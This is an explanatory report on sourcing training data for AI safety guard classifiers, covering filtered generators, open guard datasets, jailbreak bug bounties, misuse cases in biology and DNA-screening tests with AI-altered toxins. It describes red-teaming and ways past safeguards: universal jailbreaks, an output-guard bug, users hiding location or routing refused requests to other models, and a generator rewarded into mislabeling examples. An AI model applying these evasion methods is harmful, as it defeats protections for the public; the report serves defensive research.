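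OpenAI already keeps its policy text private, though for a somewhat different reason. An attacker could learn from a detailed policy where the boundary lies, even if it contains no recipe. OpenAI did give the policy and the monitors' written reasoning to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It says this access made weaknesses easier for the institute to find than they would be for a malicious user. According to OpenAI's account of the collaboration, the institute also received helpful-only models.

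A guard needs less knowledge to apply a broader policy. A filtered guard could probably enforce a ban on all detailed advice about viruses, because it would only have to recognize the topic and the presence of detail. But broad policies also block legitimate questions, as biologists found when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. OpenAI's narrower "meaningfully uplifting" standard requires more knowledge, because nobody can apply it reliably without some idea of what would work in a laboratory.

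Two earlier experiments suggest that written instructions are not enough even for a knowledgeable model. With instructions alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than Sharma and colleagues' trained guards and cancelled the benefit of Chen and colleagues' filter. Both experiments used a general model without the special training in applying policies that gpt-oss-safeguard has. Such training can improve how a guard interprets a rule, but practice on spam would not teach it what a dangerous procedure looks like.

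A developer could measure how much the missing knowledge matters by fine-tuning two guards in the same way, one from a filtered model and one from an otherwise identical unfiltered model. The developer would give both guards the same policy and test them on expert-labelled answers that avoid the policy's wording. If the filtered guard did as well as the unfiltered one, the case for relying on a written policy would be much stronger. The test would still need hazardous answers, but far fewer than training a classifier does.

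### Labelling compared with writing

The experts who labelled OpenAI's test cases had to understand dangerous biology, but they didn't have to write hazardous answers themselves. Reading and labelling an answer takes much less time than writing a realistic one, and it creates no new hazardous text. Some experts who would refuse to write instructions for a weapon might be willing to label them.

Expert labelling would correct one fault of the invented Tessavane guard, because an expert could mark the filtered generator's vague and mistaken answers as useless. But labelling wouldn't make those answers correct, so the developer would still have hardly any hazardous answers and would need another source of texts.

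Judging whether a procedure would work can also be hard for experts. To build a test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down 52 laboratory procedures they had used, then describe errors and the failures that resulted. Twelve other scientists with doctorates tried to identify the errors, and the 80th percentile score among them was 36.4%. Labelling is easier, since the expert has to decide only how much an answer would help, not what is wrong with it. Still, a virologist may be a poor judge of a method from another branch of biology, so a developer may need several kinds of specialist.

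GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on the same questions, or 63.5% after an adjustment for the ones it refused. An unfiltered model might judge unfamiliar procedures better than many of the experts available to a developer, and it could label far more texts. OpenAI has combined expert and model judgment in tests of what its models know. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens, wrote detailed marking schemes for one set of questions about biological threats. A version of o1-preview without its safety measures then graded the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the scheme and the grader after comparing the grades with a biosecurity expert's. A guard builder with an unfiltered model could label training examples in the same way, with experts checking a sample.

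Labelled traffic also lacks examples of anything users haven't yet tried. OpenAI filled such gaps in Astra's test set with synthetic examples, which experts then checked. If the generator is filtered, the developer could ask experts to write those few examples or get them from a model someone else trained.

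## Open guard models: examples taken from other developers' models

Teams that publish guards for anyone to download rarely have a helpful-only frontier model, so most of them get their hazardous examples from models that other developers trained. Their papers describe the methods in some detail, and a few report experiments that change one source of examples at a time to measure its effect.

These teams describe their difficulty as getting models to stop refusing. The models they can use contain plenty of information about fraud, theft and violence, but developers have trained most of them not to help with such things. The teams' methods find or make a model that will write a harmful answer, but don't address the case where a model lacks the knowledge to write one.

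### Four recipes

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) took answers from a mixture of models, some of which would not refuse. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write answers at set levels of severity. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) describes using base models to write answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Astroware, 2026) describes an input guard, which needs no answers.

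| Guard | Training examples | Source of harmful requests | Source of harmful answers | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86,759 | Language models, chatbot users and paid writers | Mainly eight models, three of them tuned not to refuse | Mostly GPT-4 |
| BingoGuard | 54,897 | Earlier public datasets | Llama and Mistral models, each trained for one level of severity | The level that the writing model was trained for |
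| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | Language models, starting from seed requests | Base models such as Qwen2.5-72B, and people | A vote among several Qwen models |
| HaloGuard | 1,227,290 | An unnamed language model | None | The kind of request the model was asked for, checked by another model |

Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic request to their eight models with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse. Five of the models were ordinary chatbots, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. The other three were versions of Dolphin, a family of open models that outside developers had fine-tuned not to refuse. To check GPT-4's labels, they had people label 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 92% of requests but only 82% of answers, which suggests that answers are harder to judge.

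Yin and colleagues wanted answers that varied in severity, from general discussion of a harmful subject (level 1) to instructions a reader could act on (level 4). They fine-tuned a chatbot to answer harmful requests and had other models rewrite its answers at each level. Human annotators then picked between 273 and 502 good examples per level. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate set of models on each level's examples and used them to write answers in bulk, so no person had to label those answers.

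The Qwen team's method is simpler, because a base model has never learned to refuse. *Libra* (2025) describes a similar method for a Chinese-language guard, in which base and chatbot versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models wrote the answers. The Qwen team also paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't treat "make" as a sign of danger.

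HaloGuard's pairs are harder to tell apart because both requests stay on the same topic. For example, an arsonist's question about flammable liquids might be paired with a fire investigator's. Harmless near-misses like the investigator's question make up 48% of the full dataset, and harmful requests make up 35%. Astroware used other developers' models to translate much of the data into 46 languages. For a typical language, the models refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful requests. One refusal, written in Swahili, got past a filter that looked for English phrases and entered the data labeled "harmless".

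### Changing one source at a time

Rao and colleagues retrained their guard several times, leaving out a different source each time. Real users' conversations supplied only 1,888 requests, about 2% of the data. Without them, the guard's F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 100) fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a public test made of real users' prompts, but by only 0.2 points on WildGuard's own test, which is synthetic. Requests by paid writers made up another 11%. Leaving these out cut the average F1 for answers on public tests from 82.4 to 76.4, even though the paid writers had supplied no answers. Training a guard to classify requests apparently helps it classify answers too.

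In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with a guard for finance, medicine and law. They trained it on 19,907 synthetic examples from these fields, 27,887 human-written examples and 8,859 examples from real conversations.

| Training data | F1 on requests, public tests | F1 on requests, specialist test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| Without specialist synthetic examples | 85.1 | 85.3 |
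| Without human-written examples | 81.3 | 93.4 |
| Without real conversations | 84.1 | 93.2 |

In both experiments, a data source helped most on tests that resembled it. Removing a source also shrinks the training set, but that can't explain the ToxicChat result, where 2% of the data made such a large difference.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) replaced the whole dataset instead. They trained the same Llama model once on WildGuard's data and once on another public set, Aegis 2.0, using explanations of the labels written by a DeepSeek model. The average F1 was 84.1 with WildGuard's data and 84.6 with Aegis, compared with 77.4 before training. Training on a random 5,000 of WildGuard's examples worked as well as training on the full set, and training on 500 gave an F1 of 82.8. The guard's ability to recognize broad harms therefore seems to come mostly from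 its base model, with the examples mainly teaching it the policy's boundaries.

Adding text from a borrowed model doesn't always help. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Dolphin model on examples that were hard for a small guard, then trained the guard on 10,000 new examples from that model. F1 rose by 2 to 4 points on three public tests but fell from 68.6 to 57.2 on ToxicChat. A measure that doesn't depend on the guard's threshold improved on ToxicChat, so the guard may have become better at ranking texts while its threshold became less suitable. Ilin and colleagues also tried rewarding the Dolphin model for examples that the guard misclassified. The model learned to write harmful text for the "safe" label and safe text for the "harmful" label, so the examples were hard only because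 their labels were wrong.

None of these papers compares several generators with one while holding everything else constant. Yin and colleagues come closest. They trained the first version of their guard on answers from a single fine-tuned model. For the second, they replaced some of those answers with ones from their larger group of models that the first guard had missed, keeping the number of examples the same. Average F1 on public tests of answers rose from 82.1 to 84.1, and the share of harmful answers caught on their own test rose from 75.9% to 79.2%. But the new answers also differed in severity and difficulty, so the number of generators may explain little of the gain.

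There is even less evidence on near-miss examples. *Granite Guardian* (2024) and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describe pairing or contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, as HaloGuard does, but *HaloGuard 1.0* has no comparison with a guard trained without the pairs. The clearest controlled test is still the one by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. Such a test also has to keep the ratio of safe to harmful examples fixed, because in the Qwen team's preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples was enough to make a guard more permissive with borderline texts.

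*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an accidental test of leaving out harmless examples. In an early version, Astroware translated only the harmful requests. The guard learned to associate non-Latin writing with danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Astroware then translated the harmless counterparts as well. On a later multilingual test, the smaller of its two guards wrongly flagged 22.5% of harmless requests in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, about the same as the 22.1% it flagged in English. It still wrongly flagged 68.5% in Indian languages.

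### Public benchmarks and new tests

Guard developers mostly report scores on the same few public benchmarks. Choi and colleagues compared several guards on those benchmarks and on new requests from finance, medicine and law. To write the new requests, they collected 2,646 technical terms and gave GPT-4o the Wikipedia summary for each. In one request, the user asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. The user therefore wants to mislead somebody, which a guard that doesn't know the term could easily miss.

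| Guard | Requests, public tests | Requests, specialist test | Answers, public tests | Answers, specialist test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 36.7 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 68.4 | 17.3 | 58.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 78.9 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |

These are F1 scores, which depend partly on the share of harmful texts in each test, so small differences between columns mean little. ShieldGemma's drop is too large to dismiss for this reason. It missed nearly all of the specialist material, which would have been hard to predict from its public scores.

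WildGuard's score on requests barely changed, although its makers had not aimed at these professions. Its base model had presumably already learned enough about finance, medicine and law. ExpGuard scored higher partly because its training examples and the test came from the same process. Without the specialist examples, it scored 85.3 on requests, close to WildGuard's 84.4. Those examples add 8 points, some of which may come from learning how GPT-4o writes such questions, as with the Tessavane guard that did so well on answers from its own source.

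Removing the specialist examples lowered ExpGuard's F1 on answers only from 92.7 to 92.0. The harmful answers came from a model that complied with the requests, and a different model wrote the refusals, so a guard could classify many answers correctly by detecting refusals, without using any knowledge of the subject.

On Yin and colleagues' test, WildGuard caught 86.0% of answers at level 3, which give detailed instructions, but only 50.0% at level 2, which describe a harmful process in general terms. An average score would not show this difference. Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard's training answers were mostly at levels 3 and 4. BingoGuard, whose training data included milder answers, caught 75.2% at level 2, although it too had the advantage of being tested on its own developers' benchmark.

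A high benchmark score can also depend on the threshold and on whose policy the labels follow. Astroware's smaller guard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public tests, ahead of open guards up to 30 times its size. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. On the English part of the multilingual test, it wrongly flagged 22.1% and missed 0.3%, which suggests a much stricter threshold. Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors on public tests and concluded that 77% of the missed requests labeled harmful were harmless, including "Tell me a joke about men". But Astroware judged the requests by its own constitution, so another developer might disagree.

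### Why an output guard should learn from model answers

Many labelled datasets for training output guards consist of text written by people rather than language models. In *STAR*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) studied this mismatch with a guard that detects health advice in a chatbot's answers. The existing datasets included sentences from medical research and posts from online forums. A chatbot is more likely to restate the question, list some options and tell the user to see a doctor. A guard trained on forum posts might learn their style along with the signs of advice.

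Cheng and colleagues turned the human text into model text by asking a small Llama model what question each passage might answer, then having the same model answer that question. To save labelling work, they grouped similar answers into clusters, labelled the answer at the centre of each cluster by hand, and gave the rest of the cluster the same label.

On 402 labelled texts, a guard trained only on the existing datasets was right 80.6% of the time, and one trained only on synthetic answers was right 77.6% of the time. The best guard, trained first on a mixture of the two and then on synthetic answers alone, was right 85.1% of the time. Model-written text was therefore useful as an addition to human text but not as a replacement for it.

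The order was different on 5,000 answers from a real system. Only eight of them contained health advice, so the results depend mostly on false alarms. The numbers of false alarms and misses below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Training data | False alarms | Health advice missed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 194 | 1 |
| Synthetic answers only | 123 | 0 |
| Mixture | 35 | 3 |
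| Mixture, then synthetic answers | 143 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues call the guard trained on the mixture their best on real data because it raised so few false alarms. It also missed three of the eight pieces of advice, though eight is too few to estimate how often it would miss such advice. Both guards trained last on synthetic answers caught all eight and raised fewer false alarms than the guard trained only on existing datasets. This is modest but direct evidence that training on text resembling a chatbot's answers helps an output guard in use.

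The method is less suited to dangerous subjects. The Llama model is given the original passage only when it writes the question, so the facts in its answer come from its training. One passage about an acne treatment led to the question "What is the best diet for me?" and an answer about dieting. Cheng and colleagues started from passages that all contained health advice, but only 18% of the resulting answers contained any for one dataset and 54% for another. A wrong answer about a weapon is also a poor example of hazardous content, whereas wrong health advice still counts as health advice. A developer could avoid both problems by leaving the passage in the prompt when the model writes the answer, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they had a Llama model rewrite papers. The passage could also come from another developer's model, and the filtered generator could then rewrite it in the style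 of the text that the guard will check.

### How deep the borrowed knowledge goes

The open guards cover broad harms, and much of their training text requires no specialist knowledge. For example, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can write a convincing scam email. Models of about that size wrote many of the answers in WildGuard's and BingoGuard's data, and the published methods check whether an answer is harmful or suitably severe, not whether it would work. A model trained to write at severity level 4 will presumably produce confident, detailed instructions on any subject, including subjects it can't write about accurately. The guard would then learn to recognize the appearance of a dangerous answer, which was the Tessavane guard's weakness.

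The papers on these guards offer little evidence about chemistry or biology. HaloGuard's constitution has separate policies for chemical, biological, and radiological and nuclear weapons, each with only a narrow range of harmless exceptions. But Astroware reports no separate score for these policies, so the guard could miss weapons questions or often flag ordinary chemistry despite its average of 90.9.

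The nearest evidence is the medical part of Choi and colleagues' test. WildGuard's F1 on answers was 62.8 in medicine, compared with 82.4 in finance and 83.1 in law. ExpGuard, which had trained on medical examples, was also weakest in medicine, at 86.2. These figures suggest that medicine is harder for guards, but the medical labels are also less certain. Researchers who were bank professionals checked the finance labels, while the medical labels rest on agreement between language models. The harmful medical answers came from a 2023 Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Choi and colleagues chose it because older models comply more readily than current ones, but a newer and larger model would probably know more medicine.

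Larger open models can supply more knowledge. Several do well on WMDP's biology questions, so a developer that used one could at least get examples with the right vocabulary and many correct facts. The developer would still need experts to tell which procedures were sound.

### If the borrowed models are filtered too

If the developers of open models filtered hazardous biology out of their pretraining data, a base version would answer a dangerous question without refusing, but it would answer wrongly. Versions tuned to comply and models trained to write at a set severity would lack the same knowledge.

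Guard builders already use filtered models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o write their harmful requests. That was reasonable for finance but would be riskier for chemical weapons. Astroware used the larger gpt-oss model to translate HaloGuard's requests into Arabic, Persian and Urdu, which risks losing some technical terms. Astroware doesn't name the model that wrote the English requests, so outsiders can't tell whether it was filtered.

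Filtering would also affect the labelling and the guard itself. The Qwen team used Qwen models to write and label answers, and as the base of the finished guard. If the same subject were missing from all of them, the answers would be wrong, the labelling models would miss the errors, and the guard would lack the background to do better. The gap in the guard's base model is especially worrying because Sreedhar and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough only when the model had already learned about the harms. Choi and colleagues took their three labelling models from different developers to make shared mistakes less likely, but that precaution would fail if all three developers had filtered out the same subject.

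Older models would remain available, since a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Older datasets would too. Yin and colleagues took requests from WildGuard's data, and Astroware used WildGuard's requests as style examples. Guard builders could keep using these models and datasets for years, but the models' knowledge would become outdated, their answers would look less and less like those of current chatbots, and every guard that reused the same examples would have the same gaps.

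A developer could also train a filtered open model further on hazardous documents. Maiwald and colleagues' repair of a filtered protein model suggests that this can take few resources, although the amount may be quite different for language models. The developer would then need a collection of dangerous text, which it could do without if it borrowed an unfiltered model.

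## Bounty programmes and detected misuse: examples from attackers and users

People who try to misuse a chatbot also produce training examples for its guard classifier. Their requests contain disguises that nobody at the company had thought of, and the developer can store each request with the chatbot's answer. Some of these people are red teamers in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Others are users whose misuse the developer discovers later.

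### Anthropic's first bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty on their prototype guards through HackerOne, a company that organizes such schemes. They invited 405 people from 800 applicants and estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the guards blocked them at least three times. Participants looked for a universal attack, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Everyone received the same ten CBRN questions, which were chosen to reveal nothing dangerous themselves. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered.

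Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that the red teaming took 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They analyzed 85 of the 113 reports they received. Some of the excluded reports described attacks on the wrong subject. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's, though nine contained answers to more than six. When they required the full detail, no report contained more than five. One report at first seemed to contain all ten, but only because a software error sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output guard had flagged an answer.

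The ten questions limit what a guard could learn from these reports. The reports contain many disguises, which should help a guard recognize the same disguises around other questions. But if none of the ten questions is about Tessavane, the reports can't teach a guard what the steps for making it look like. Anthropic also needed questions it could safely show to hundreds of strangers, so the reports presumably omit topics where even the question is sensitive. The examples are also spread unevenly across the questions, since only four reports answered the hardest one with half the detail and more than 30 answered the easiest.

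An attack may also fail to produce a dangerous answer. When Sharma and colleagues sent a random 10% of the bounty's prompts to a helpful-only model with no guard, only about 16% got an answer with at least half the usual detail. They think this is because participants often changed a question's meaning while disguising it. An input guard might reasonably flag the other 84% as attempted attacks, but an output guard trained to treat their answers as hazardous would learn to flag harmless text.

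High scores were also unreliable labels. Sharma and colleagues read high-scoring reports by hand and found many answers that matched points in the marking scheme but gave no instructions anyone could use to cause harm.

### Grading, and what a filtered generator would change

The marking schemes came from a helpful-only model, which answered each question five times. A participant's answer passed if it covered at least half as many points as the model's answers did on average. If the scheme for a question about Tessavane had 12 points and the model's answers covered eight on average, the pass mark would be four. If a filtered model had written the scheme, many of the 12 points would have been wrong. Anthropic would then have paid participants for extracting those mistakes, and a correct answer might have failed.

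A bounty on a generator trained on filtered data would yield plenty of disguised requests but hardly any correct dangerous answers, because the model doesn't know them. Participants would also earn very little and might give up. The developer could run the bounty with the guard on an unfiltered model, as it would for other tests of the guard, or send the successful requests to a helpful-only model afterwards.

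Even an unfiltered model often gives poor answers under attack. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Answers collected in a bounty are therefore often worse than the same model's answers to plain questions. They are realistic examples of what an output guard has to catch, but the guard also needs good answers in its training data, in case an attacker finds a method that reduces answer quality less.

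### The 2026 follow-up

Anthropic opened its next test to the public. The Decoder (2025) reported that after about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages, someone had passed all eight levels, though nobody had yet found a universal attack. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later bounty on an updated version of the guards that the company had not yet deployed.

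In the 2026 paper on the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues compared red teaming of four designs. They counted a serious weakness when an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
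| One whole-exchange guard | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a guard | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The last design withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, and no attack on it answered all eight questions with half the detail. Its rate is the lowest in the table, but it rests on a single weakness. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 weaknesses on average. If weaknesses turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none is

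e^(−3.7) · (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

There is roughly a 12% chance of a result this good even if the new design were no better than the old one. For the last two designs, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes probably made weaknesses easier to find, which strengthens the case for the newer designs.

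The bounty also missed some universal attacks on the third design. Experts working outside the bounty found them, but needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A guard trained only on bounty data would have no examples of these attacks.

Almost 1.7 million attempts exposed only 21 serious weaknesses. The developer also gets many partial successes and a huge number of failures, but a guard learns less from attacks it already blocks. The examples are also repetitive, because someone who finds a promising disguise will try it again with small changes. Splitting the attempts at random between training and testing would put near-copies in both sets and make the guard look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by using different red teamers for testing.

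### Turning a few attacks into many

A developer can use a language model to turn one of the few successful attacks it detects into many training examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response*, a few months before Anthropic published its first guards. They took six attack strategies and assumed that the developer had caught one successful example of each. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, keeping the style of the caught attack but asking for something else. The researchers trained an input guard on these variants and on harmless requests, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless requests as before.

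Averaged over three generators, this cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions of those strategies. Much of the reduction came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues instead trained the guard on repeated copies of the caught attacks, 12% of new attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with all the variants. The new attacks contained different requests from the caught ones, so the guard had learned to recognize the disguises around unfamiliar requests. However, the requests came from a general collection of harmful behaviors, not from specialist chemistry or biology.

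A filtered model might be able to write such variants, since it only has to copy a disguise and change the topic, not answer the request, though its questions would be those of a novice. Peng and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 40% less often when the strongest models wrote the variants than when the weakest did, though the improvement was not steady.

The method depends on somebody noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could identify harmful answers after sending them, and used another language model to judge the answers. Judging answers about weapons would require knowledge of weapons. Peng and colleagues also warn that responding quickly may not be enough where a single answer could cause great harm.

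Anthropic later made the idea part of its safeguards for more capable models. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes looking for successful attacks through a bounty programme, classifiers that check conversations afterwards, and partnerships that share threat information. The company says it can then generate synthetic attacks similar to those it finds and train a new guard on them.

Automated red teaming goes further by having the model invent attacks instead of copying them. For their prototype, Sharma and colleagues at first kept every invented attack that drew a harmful answer. The resulting guard flagged too many harmless requests, and many of the attacks had drifted from the question they were meant to get answered. The team then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question.

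Sharma and colleagues balanced the attacks with about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together usually made up less than 2% of the training data. This material helped the prototype, but they left it out of the chemical weapons system because the "benign" examples came too close to the forbidden categories.

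Near-miss examples from the constitution had helped the same system, so closeness to the boundary was not the problem by itself. But a model asked to write general questions about a dangerous subject can produce one that crosses the boundary and still keeps its original label. Asking whether Tessavane is legal is plainly harmless, but asking how inspectors would recognize a Tessavane workshop is harder to classify, because the answer could also help someone hide one. Cunningham and colleagues still list automated red teaming among the ways to improve future training data.

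### Five cases of worrying biology research

Users who may really want dangerous answers are much harder to find than red teamers, who only pretend to want them, and companies rarely publish what they learn about such users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. It does not claim that the researchers involved meant any harm.

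| Subject | Use of Claude | Response of the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for research that would alter the virus | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu | Planning experiments, analyzing data and editing | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Did not block it |
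| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimize them, with the stated aim of developing medicines | Let most of it through |
| Toxins | Redesigning toxins by computer, and writing progress reports | Let most of it through |

These cases include kinds of work that a developer might not think to put in training data. A model generating examples would readily produce a request for "instructions", but it is less likely to produce a quarterly progress report that deliberately obscures which toxin it is about. The users were also working scientists, so their requests could add the expertise missing from the beginner-like examples that a filtered model writes.

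The cases can also reveal gaps in a guard's rules. Anthropic says its guard allowed the venom and toxin research by design, because the guard was meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds. More training examples under the same rules would not have made the guard block this research. A developer would first have to decide whether to forbid such work, and could then add a category to the constitution and generate examples of it.

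Anthropic says it incorporated its findings into its safeguards, but doesn't say whether it trained a guard on the conversations. Training on them would be difficult, because the evidence often lies outside any one exchange. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and most of the help was clerical. If a developer labelled all those messages hazardous, the guard would learn to flag routine data analysis.

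### Why intent is hard to label

Research that could make a virus more dangerous can also help scientists develop a vaccine or recognize a natural outbreak. Anthropic says openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, since a careful one would present the work as beneficial. Some researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

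Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research in the five cases had to a state weapons program. To judge that, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country has such a program. Some of the researchers had hidden their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Koblentz said this could mean they were being secretive or simply wanted the best tools available.

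A guard that reads only one exchange lacks this context. A developer could ask experts to label how much an answer would help someone make a weapon, and leave judgements of intent to investigators who can see the whole account. Such labels would be closer to the standard in OpenAI's biology policy. Anthropic similarly argues that a classifier for advanced biology cannot both allow the beneficial work and prevent the harmful work, and that companies should offer such capabilities only to users they have verified.

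### Rarity and privacy

Five cases in nine months is a tiny supply of examples, even if Anthropic left others out. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One case can contain thousands of messages, but they resemble each other because they come from one project. Real cases are therefore more useful for testing a guard, or as models for synthetic examples, than as the bulk of its training data. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's guard included conversations of this kind.

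Privacy rules further reduce the supply of training examples. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of their conversations. A guard can still block a request as it arrives, but afterwards there is no record for investigators to read or for the developer to train on. The platform behind the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its traffic. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because its developers also used Claude through ordinary accounts. After Anthropic banned those accounts, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

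Sharma and colleagues avoided real conversations even for harmless examples, which they collected from contractors. This protects users but may make the guard worse, since Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve it.

A developer with a filtered generator would probably catch even fewer useful cases. An expert who got wrong answers would soon notice and leave. The chikungunya platform's developers had already built a way to switch to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and they could do the same for requests that a filtered model answered badly. The filtered model's developer would keep the first few questions, but the rest of the conversation, including any correct answers, would be on another company's servers.

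## DNA order screening: examples generated with protein design models

Companies that make DNA to order also screen for dangerous orders, and they have even fewer real attacks to learn from than chatbot developers do. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

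A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier its sequence, written as a string of letters. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that screening software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, and the supplier separately checks who the customer is and what the order is for.

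This method finds a hazard only if it resembles something already in the database. Protein design tools can produce sequences unlike any found in nature, so resemblance is no longer a dependable sign of risk, as Diggans explained on a Microsoft Research podcast. Similarly, a plagiarism checker catches an essay copied word for word but may miss one that makes the same argument in new words.

### Altered versions of 72 proteins

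In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used openly available design tools to generate thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin on a computer, then asked DNA suppliers to screen them. The podcast names two suppliers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, while The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports four. The screening missed nearly all the altered versions, and Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, puts the share at up to 100%. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 altered versions of a toxin through it, and it caught almost none.

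The researchers kept the result confidential while the software makers worked on updates, as security researchers do with a new software flaw. They also built a much larger test, published in *Science* in October 2025, with 72 harmful proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people, and about 76,000 altered versions. Science News reports that the original programs flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the altered versions. After the updates, the programs missed about 3%.

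The examples were useful because the software makers could learn from them what the design tools leave unchanged. Beal's team found that some features of the toxin survived in the altered versions, and changed its program to look for them. Adding more natural toxins to the database would not have revealed which features survive.

Nobody made any of the altered proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of them would be toxic. The invented Tessavane guard had a similar problem with its training answers, but the problem is less serious here because a supplier loses little by reviewing an order for a broken toxin. It still makes the 3% hard to interpret, because the danger depends on how many of the missed versions would work.

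The 3% also applies only to the kinds of alteration the researchers' tools produced. A newer tool might change the features that the updated programs rely on, which would be another case of distribution shift.

### Further tests of the updated programs

Some of the same researchers have since tested the updated programs on short fragments, because a customer can order a gene in pieces. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut 5,505 hazardous sequences into about 700,000 fragments. They also cut up 1,036 harmless sequences, mostly altered versions of harmless proteins. Without these near-miss examples, a program could score well by flagging anything that a design tool had altered.

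Two of the four programs handled most fragments about as well as whole sequences. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues scored the programs with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

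TP and TN are the numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences that the program labels correctly. FP is the number of harmless sequences it flags, and FN is the number of hazardous sequences it misses. A perfect program scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. In one of the harder tests, the four programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

A supplier choosing between programs would need to know more than this score. Suppose one program catches 95% of the 5,505 hazardous sequences but also flags 30% of the 1,036 harmless ones. Another catches only 83% but raises no false alarms. Both score 0.66, although the second misses more than three times as many hazards. (These rates are invented.)

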